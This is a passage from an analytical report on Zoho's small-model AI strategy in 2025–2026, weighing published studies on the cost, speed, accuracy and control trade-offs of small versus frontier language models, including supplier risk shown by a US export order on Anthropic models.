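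Continuous batching lets a server start a new request as soon as another in the batch finishes. A chip can serve many users in one pass through the parameters, but their answers differ in length. If four answers run to 20, 40, 60 and 400 tokens, and the server waits for all four to finish before it accepts more requests, it generates only 520 tokens in the time it could have generated 1,600 (four times 400).

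Speculative decoding pairs a small model with a large one. The small model drafts the next *k* tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It accepts them up to the first one it rejects and then supplies one token of its own. If each drafted token has a chance *a* of being accepted, independently of the others, the expected number of tokens per large-model pass is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a).

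With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this comes to about 3.4. Drafting also takes time. If a 1.3B model drafts for a 7B one and time is proportional to size, four drafts take about three-quarters as long as one pass of the 7B model, so the overall speed-up is about 1.9 times. With a 70B model as the checker, it would be about 3.1 times. If the small model is right only half the time, the 7B pairing is just 11% faster.

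Speculative decoding preserves the quality of the large model's answers if it uses the right acceptance rule. That makes it a more careful use of a small model than the router of 2025, which relied on users to catch the small model's mistakes. It saves time but increases total computation, because the large model also checks tokens that it then rejects. It works best when the chip would otherwise be idle while waiting for data from memory. The gain is smaller on a busy server, where continuous batching already keeps the chip occupied.

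Large models also benefit from these techniques. A 70B model takes about 35 GB at 4 bits and fits on one H100, whereas at 16 bits it needs at least two. A small model is still cheaper, but it now saves less money per request, while an employee loses as much time as before reading a useless summary. Cheap inference therefore makes a larger model easier to justify in borderline cases.

### The larger Zia models

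Zoho does not seem to have released the larger Zia models it promised by the end of 2025, including a 70B model that the analyst firm Techaisle had also reported as planned. The models discussed at ZohoDay26 were still small, and in June 2026 Zoho's product page still listed only the original 1.3B, 2.6B and 7B models. No later launch of a larger model is known. Zoho could have deployed one without announcing it, but that would be odd given how widely it had announced the plan.

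The product page has "COMING SOON" above its heading for the 7B model, which Zoho announced in July 2025. The model may not have reached all customers, or nobody may have updated the page. The status of the 200B model that Vegesna expected "early next year" is harder to judge because the article quoting him is undated.

The missing models matter to Ramamoorthy's argument because he had conceded that larger models reason better, and the bigger Zia models were supposed to provide this better reasoning. Open-weight models and outside providers' models can provide it instead, and Zoho was making the outside providers' models easier to use. *Switch between multiple LLMs instantly for tailored Zia experiences*, an undated Zoho notice, announces that customers can keep several language models enabled at once and switch between them inside Zia's assistant. Before that, they could use only one at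 a time.

### Zia Chat

On 23 September 2026 Zoho launched Zia Chat, a single chat window for its business applications. According to a Press Trust of India report in Business Standard (2026), an employee can ask it to summarise customer records, turn data into charts or spreadsheets, draft emails, assign tasks or hand a longer job to an agent. It works within employees' existing permissions. Early access was due to begin a month later, in English.

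In 2025, Ramamoorthy told SecurityBrief Australia that Zoho was "never going to expose [Zia LLM] via a chatbot". He added that Zia LLM was not ChatGPT and was there to power features across Zoho's products, so he seems to have been ruling out a general-purpose chatbot for the public. Zia Chat may not be a reversal, even if it uses Zia LLM, because a chat window over a company's own records is a different product. Business Standard calls Zia Chat model-agnostic, meaning that each organisation chooses which AI models to run it on, but doesn't report whether Zia LLM is one of the choices.

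The more definite change is that the customer can now choose the model. In 2025 Zoho's software picked a model size for each request, whereas an organisation that uses Zia Chat can pick a frontier model for everything and pay accordingly. Sridhar Vembu, Zoho's co-founder and chief scientist, still presented the product as a way to save money, saying the goal was to "commoditise intelligence" so that customers could work without high token costs. The saving is plausible if Zia Chat finds the right records and sends the model only those, since providers usually charge by the token. The report gives no figure for it.

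### Zoho's costs in 2026

Three weeks later Vembu described Zoho's finances in a post on X. According to Prokerala's *Zoho freezes pay hikes as AI-driven costs rise dramatically*, republished from the news agency IANS, he wrote that prices of data centre servers had risen fourfold and that AI usage was increasing rapidly. Zoho had cut its marketing budget and told employees that they could not have their usual pay increase. It had not increased its headcount for 18 months, and he said it would work hard to avoid mass layoffs. Prokerala and The New Indian Express, in *Zoho freezes pay hikes, cuts marketing spend amid rising AI costs* (2026), both call this a freeze in their headlines, though Vembu's phrase could also mean a smaller rise.

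He gave no amounts, and "AI usage" could mean customers using Zoho's features, engineers using tools like Claude, or both. His account therefore doesn't show whether right-sizing saved Zoho money, since the bill might have been much larger without it. It does show that small models and private data centres did not protect the company from the cost of AI. A business that owns its servers avoids the cloud provider's profit margin, but it has to pay the new price whenever it buys more servers.

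Zoho had also tried to reduce hardware costs. In June it announced Nathu La, a server it had designed itself. According to Eco News' *Zoho Corporation Unveils Nathu La, a Designed-in-House Server* (2026), the company claims that the server lowers the total cost of ownership by 20 to 30% and power consumption by 12 to 18%. Even if the entire cost saving came off the purchase price, a server whose price had quadrupled would still cost about three times as much as before.

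Zoho's figure for 2026 is about six billion AI calls a month, well below the 16 billion that Ramamoorthy gave Ghatak in 2025. A fall would contradict Vembu's statement that usage was rising fast. If Agrawal was right that the 16 billion covered half a year, the monthly figure was about 2.7 billion, and growth from there to six billion would fit Vembu's statement much better. Zoho may also have changed what it counts as a call. Until it explains the difference, any cost per request calculated from these figures would be unreliable.

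### How analysts responded in 2026

The analysts at ZohoDay26 were again favourable. Annand and Randall summarised Ramamoorthy's position without objection, including his view that language models are best at translating and summarising and should not be the main engine for reasoning over structured data. Frost & Sullivan praised the company's discipline and thought its strategy might prove one of the more durable in business software. They also liked Ramamoorthy's caution about artificial general intelligence, a less enthusiastic view than the one Chakraborty had reported in 2023. Neither firm describes testing a model.

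Jason English of Intellyx went further than Ramamoorthy, saying in *Enabling Creators & Developers with AI as Zoho Turns 30* that the race to build the largest model would not be sustainable in the long run. He was interviewing Tejas Gadhia, Zoho's head evangelist for AI and developer platforms, in a video that Intellyx made for Zoho, according to the page's heading. Gadhia compared the price of AI tools to that of early Uber rides, which cost four or five dollars because investors were paying for part of them. A company that builds its work around a subsidised frontier model may face a much larger bill later. Running an open-weight model on its own servers gives the company some protection against that, but not against the price of the servers, as Vembu's post showed.

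Forrester called Zoho's approach to AI pragmatic because it matched large and small models to different uses, though the firm did not name Ramamoorthy. It predicted that Zoho would keep undercutting other vendors by owning everything from the data centre up. Vembu's post makes that prediction somewhat less certain but does not refute it, since competitors also need servers and may pass the higher price on to their customers.

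Zoho was moving its applications onto AppOS, a shared platform on which customers and partners can build programs with the help of AI. Ramamoorthy called it "vibe coding with brakes" because the platform enforces permissions and business rules on whatever people build. Forrester also raised the risk that a fault in how AppOS handles identity or access to data could affect everything that runs on it. The same platform supplies the context that is supposed to make a small model good enough.

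## What tests by others show about cost, speed, accuracy and control

Apart from its speech-recognition figures, Zoho has offered little evidence that small models perform as well as large ones. Researchers elsewhere compared the two in 2025 and 2026 and found that on narrow tasks with a fixed answer format, a model trained for the task often matches a frontier model. The results for small models are less favourable on broader work, and the savings depend heavily on how busy a company can keep its chips.

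Belcak and colleagues (2025) made the general case for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. An agent repeatedly uses its language model for a few simple tasks, such as choosing a tool and filling in its inputs in a fixed format. A model with under 10B parameters, fine-tuned on those tasks, should do them well enough and make fewer formatting mistakes. The agent's log of past calls can supply the 10,000 to 100,000 training examples. A large model remains available for open conversation and general reasoning, much as in Ramamoorthy's scheme.

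Belcak and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can bring a small model up to the standard a task requires, and that agents break hard problems into easy steps. They are answering the objection that a large model beats a small one of the same generation at any language task, however narrow. Their reply is fair if the small model only has to be good enough, but it doesn't show that the small model will be better, since a company can fine-tune a large model too.

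Belcak and colleagues also estimated how many large-model calls small models could take over in three open-source agent systems. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design report that repeats the estimate, gives it as 40 to 70%, below Ramamoorthy's 80%. Belcak and colleagues work for Nvidia, which supplies Zoho's GPUs, though they present the views as their own. It is unclear which conclusion would benefit Nvidia, because it also sells chips for large models.

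### Accuracy on business tasks

A specialised model came first in a test of contract review. For *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had six models extract up to 26 items, such as the parties and the notice period, from each of 24 public contracts. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers it finds). Olava Extract, which was trained for this job, scored 0.842. The best frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.820, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.817.

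Olava Extract's lead is narrow. It found about 444 of the 508 items that lawyers had labelled, and Gemini found about 437. GPT-5.4 found more than either, about 458, but gave more wrong answers. Each model read each contract only once, and Lincoln and colleagues calculated no margin of error. The frontier models received instructions but no worked examples, whereas Olava Extract had trained on nearly 90,000 labels written by a frontier model. Lincoln and colleagues work for Onit, the company behind Olava Extract, and do not give the model's parameter count. They call it small because it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

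General models did better than a specialised one on a test much closer to Zoho's own business. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Salesforce, one of Zoho's competitors, trained to work with customer records. Each of the test's 97 tasks was a full conversation in which the model had to take the right actions and leave the records in the right state. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each completed 91% of the tasks and Koa completed 87%, a difference of about four tasks. On the customer-service tasks, Koa completed 77%, no better than before its training, while both general models completed 92%.

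Koa has 120B parameters, so its result is not evidence for a 7B model. But it supports Ramamoorthy's claim that knowledge of a domain can make up for smaller size. The open-weight model that Salesforce started from completed 79% of the tasks, and a 550B model from the same family completed 87% without Salesforce's training. On this test, training for the domain helped as much as using a model with more than four times as many parameters.

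The evidence on IT work, ManageEngine's field, is mixed. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), a fine-tuned model sorted documents into 51 subcategories and beat frontier models by 15 to 20 percentage points, though by only 7.4 points on real data. Some of GPT-5's errors were subcategories that were not on the list. A few lines of code could reject those, so part of the gap might close without fine-tuning. The paper compares the fine-tuned model with an untuned 27B version, which suggests that the fine-tuned model was about the same size. That is large on the scale Ramamoorthy gave Intelligent CIO.

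Large models did better than a lightweight one at deciding whether a security alert was a real attack. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that on one set of 100 alerts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 attacks and 46 of the 50 false alarms. Claude and GPT-5 consistently outperformed the lightweight GPT-4o-mini. However, nobody had fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini for the job, so this was not a fair test of right-sizing as Ramamoorthy describes it.

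Fine-tuning does not guarantee a usable result either. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) tested models on the kind of triage that a help desk might want to automate. A fine-tuned Llama 3 missed 64% of the critical reports and a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 missed 31%. If a person read every report that the Llama model rated "major" or worse, they would catch 95% of the critical ones, but with a realistic mix of reports they would have to read about 74% of all reports.

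Average scores can hide such failures. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) reports that an 8B model evaluating transcripts was 90.6% accurate on one label because it answered "Pass" in all 53 test cases, including the five that should have failed. On another label, 20 synthetic examples of difficult cases were enough to remove every error, so such errors can take little data to fix once someone notices them.

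Specialised models also depend on getting the right requests. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), an 8B model fine-tuned to write customer-support replies scored 42.3 on that task, 18.1 on answering questions and 14.4 on summarising conversations. A company that uses many such models needs a reliable router, and any estimate of the system's accuracy should include the router's mistakes.

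The contact-centre company Connect tested a whole system of small models in October 2026. *Connect finds smaller AI models beat bigger rivals* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Connect's 4B model scored 72.67% on finance, healthcare and insurance tasks before tuning and 81.20% after it. Splitting the work among specialist models raised the score to 85.42%. Connect says this system beat ChatGPT and Gemini, and beat Claude on some tasks, but Sugue gives no scores for those models. The gain of about 13 points that Connect advertises over single-model designs compares its full system with the untuned model; the gain over the tuned model is 4.2 points. Connect was testing its own product, and its results are better evidence that tuning helps than that small models outperform large ones.

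Results also depend on which model the small one is compared with. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a study of social media posts rather than business documents, a fine-tuned 3B model scored 0.812, just above GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806 and clearly below Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846. A vendor could truthfully report either a win or a loss against a frontier model.

### Are LLMs 80 to 90% accurate?

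In early 2025, Ramamoorthy estimated that LLMs are 80 to 90% accurate, but he gave no test to support the figure. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and four close variants of a question, the same five averaged 86%, which looks similar to Ramamoorthy's estimate.

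Neither figure measures accuracy on office work. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Ramamoorthy was talking about corporate IT, so the study can't confirm or refute his estimate.

It does support his more general caution about unattended use. A model that is right 97% of the time still makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 requests, and the same request may succeed one time and fail the next. But inconsistency is a reason to choose a smaller model only if that model is more consistent. Among twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including their faster versions, the consistency score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

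### Cost

Belcak and colleagues put the cost of serving a 7B model at a tenth to a thirtieth of that of a 70B to 175B model, counting delay, energy and computation. That compares two models on similar hardware. A business usually compares the hourly cost of its own GPU with the price per token of somebody else's model, and then the result depends on traffic:

cost per million tokens = cost of the GPU per hour ÷ millions of tokens processed per hour.

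An idle GPU costs as much per hour as a busy one, so self-hosting costs more per token when traffic is low. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) compares self-hosting with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which listed output tokens at $12 and $15 per million in June 2026. The open-weight model Mixtral cost $3.16 per million tokens at five requests a second, but more than those services below about 1.5 to 2 requests a second. Llama and Qwen models that needed only one GPU cost about $7.60 per million with almost no traffic, or $15.20 if the company had to pay for the whole machine. These comparisons make self-hosting look better than it is for tasks like summarising email, which use mostly input tokens, because providers usually charge less for those.

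Running a model only during office hours raises the cost per token. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) lists $60,000 of hardware for the 235B version of Qwen3, with a capacity of 253 million tokens a month. At the stated speed of 400 tokens a second, that is 22 eight-hour days of use. Over three years, the hardware alone would cost about $6.60 per million tokens, compared with about $1.60 if the machine were busy day and night. Zoho, with so many users, is much more likely to keep its machines busy than a company running a model for its own staff.

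Renting a small model is often the cheapest option. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives ratios that imply prices of roughly 20 cents per million tokens for budget services and $15 for frontier ones in January 2026. A company can get most of the saving by switching from a frontier service to a budget one, without buying any hardware. Excluding wages, a consumer graphics card processing a million tokens a day would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to pay for itself against a budget service, and between four and five months against a $15 service.

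*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) measured about 288 million tokens a month from one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, at 70% utilisation. At an assumed $2 an hour, the chip would cost $1,440 for a 720-hour month, or $5 per million tokens. That is well below the frontier prices but about 25 times the budget price.

The transcript model's savings depend on volume and staff time. Its GPU cost $134 a day, and at 10,000 transcripts a day it saved $3,480 a month compared with GPT-4o. These figures imply that GPT-4o cost about 2.5 cents per transcript, so it would have been cheaper below roughly 5,400 transcripts a day. If an engineer costs $10,000 a month, spending more than about a third of their time on the model would cancel the saving at 10,000 transcripts a day. Belcak and colleagues accept that idle capacity and staff are valid objections and write that "the jury is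 still out".

Training data can cost more than running the model. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) tested models from 2023 on survey responses at Walmart. A fine-tuned narrow model had an F1 score of 96 out of 100, compared with 79 for GPT-3.5. Labelling its training examples by hand cost about $11,000, enough to classify nearly seven million responses with GPT-3.5 at $16 per 10,000. Companies can now have a frontier model write the labels, as Onit did, which should cost much less.

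Retraining a model on new tasks can make it worse at old ones. When *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* trained an 8B model on four tasks in succession, its score on the first fell from 99.5 to 25.9. With LoRA fine-tuning, the score fell less, from 97.8 to 78.6. A company that retrains its model every few months to match new procedures needs to test it on the old tasks each time as well as the new one.

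For some businesses, a small model saves too little money to matter. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) calls the saving from its small medical model "material", but 10,000 cases a year cost $72 with that model, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the larger saving, $56 a year, would barely pay for an hour of an engineer's time. In *How Lower-Cost AI Models Can Take On Production Agent Workloads*, Savich (2026) recommends including retries, escalations and human intervention in the cost of each resolved request. On that measure, a few additional errors could easily wipe out the saving.

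### Speed

Ramamoorthy's colleague John Donegan, an analyst at ManageEngine, makes the explicit argument about speed in *Why It Ops Need Right-Sized AI, Not Bigger Models*. He writes that LLMs have much higher latency (the delay before an answer) and that repetitive jobs such as creating alerts need a fast response, but he gives no timings. Ramamoorthy told resellers that small models answer faster, but he has emphasized speed much less than cost.

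The speed claim holds up well for short answers. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that a 3B model running on one consumer graphics card takes about 45 milliseconds to extract a relation between two things named in a text. A 0.36B model takes an estimated 120 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. In the Walmart test, the narrow model averaged 0.07 seconds per response and GPT-3.5 averaged about two seconds.

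Long documents are a different matter, as the contract test shows.

| Model | Reported cost per contract | Average seconds per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract, all 24 contracts together | $0.018 | 314 |
| Olava Extract, one contract at a time | $0.147 | 132 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.149 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | $0.187 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.258 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.262 | 194 |
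| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.456 | 351 |

Olava Extract was cheap only when it processed the contracts together, and each contract then took over five minutes. When it processed them one at a time, it was still slower than three of the five frontier models. That slowness won't matter to a lawyer searching 5,000 old contracts, but it might matter to one waiting for a single answer.

The costs reported for Olava Extract also appear to be too low, because they seem to count only one of the two H200 chips that Lincoln and colleagues used. Each chip costs $4.01 an hour. The batch of 24 contracts took 387 seconds, which comes to 43 cents for one chip, or 1.8 cents a contract. Counting both chips doubles the cost per contract to about 3.6 cents in a batch and 29 cents one at a time. The batch is still about 76% cheaper than the cheapest frontier model, but processing contracts one at a time would cost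 more than with any of the frontier models except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A large model can respond quickly because its provider spreads the work over many fast chips. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* reports that frontier services have lower latency per call than its own 7B model. Speed also depends on traffic. In *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, delays on a single A100 GPU rose sharply between 200 and 500 simultaneous users. A company with its own GPU has to choose between paying for spare capacity and making users wait at busy times.

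### Three kinds of control

"Control" can mean being able to find out why a model gave an answer, keeping the answer faithful to its source, or not depending on an outside supplier. Small models help more with some of these than with others.

Donegan writes that smaller models are easier to audit because their scope is limited, but that they still need controls for explainability. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* describes the internal workings of a 7B model as easier to probe than those of a frontier model with over 100B parameters, but offers no measurement. None of these studies tests whether people can explain a 7B model's answers better than a larger model's. There is still no evidence that Ramamoorthy's claim about explainability extends from the spam filter to small language models.

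Donegan's point about scope is better. If a model can only answer "Pass" or "Fail", testers can discover that it never answers "Fail" just by counting its answers. Checking a model that writes free text takes far more work. But this advantage comes from the narrow task, and the answers of a 70B model restricted to the same two options would be just as easy to count. Probing a model's internal workings requires access to its parameters, which open-weight models of any size provide.

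The contract test is also the closest evidence on faithfulness. Olava Extract had the highest precision, 0.812 against 0.783 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.686 for GPT-5.4, meaning that the smallest share of its answers lacked support in the lawyers' labels. Some of the unsupported answers may be disagreements over wording rather than inventions. The test also doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of training, and it is easier to stay faithful when extracting a clause than when writing a summary.

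None of the studies compares how faithfully models of different sizes summarize, which is what Zoho's customers would most need to know. Sugue reports Connect's finding that frontier models lost or corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 successive edits. She gives no matching figure for Connect's small models, which might well do worse.

The case for independence from suppliers became more concrete in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer. The order came from the Commerce Department (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s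 newest AI models over security risks*). The department lifted it on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026) describes the debate that followed in India, where some argued that the country should build small language models instead of relying on a few foreign companies. An Indian business that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost access to it for almost three weeks, with no notice. A model already running on the business's own servers would have kept working.

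A downloaded 120B model offers this protection as much as a 7B one. The 7B model is cheaper, so a company can afford to keep one in reserve for basic tasks. Being able to switch models also helps. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so Zoho's engineers could have kept using Sonnet and Opus. A company that runs its own models still depends on foreign suppliers for chips, as Zoho had found in 2025.
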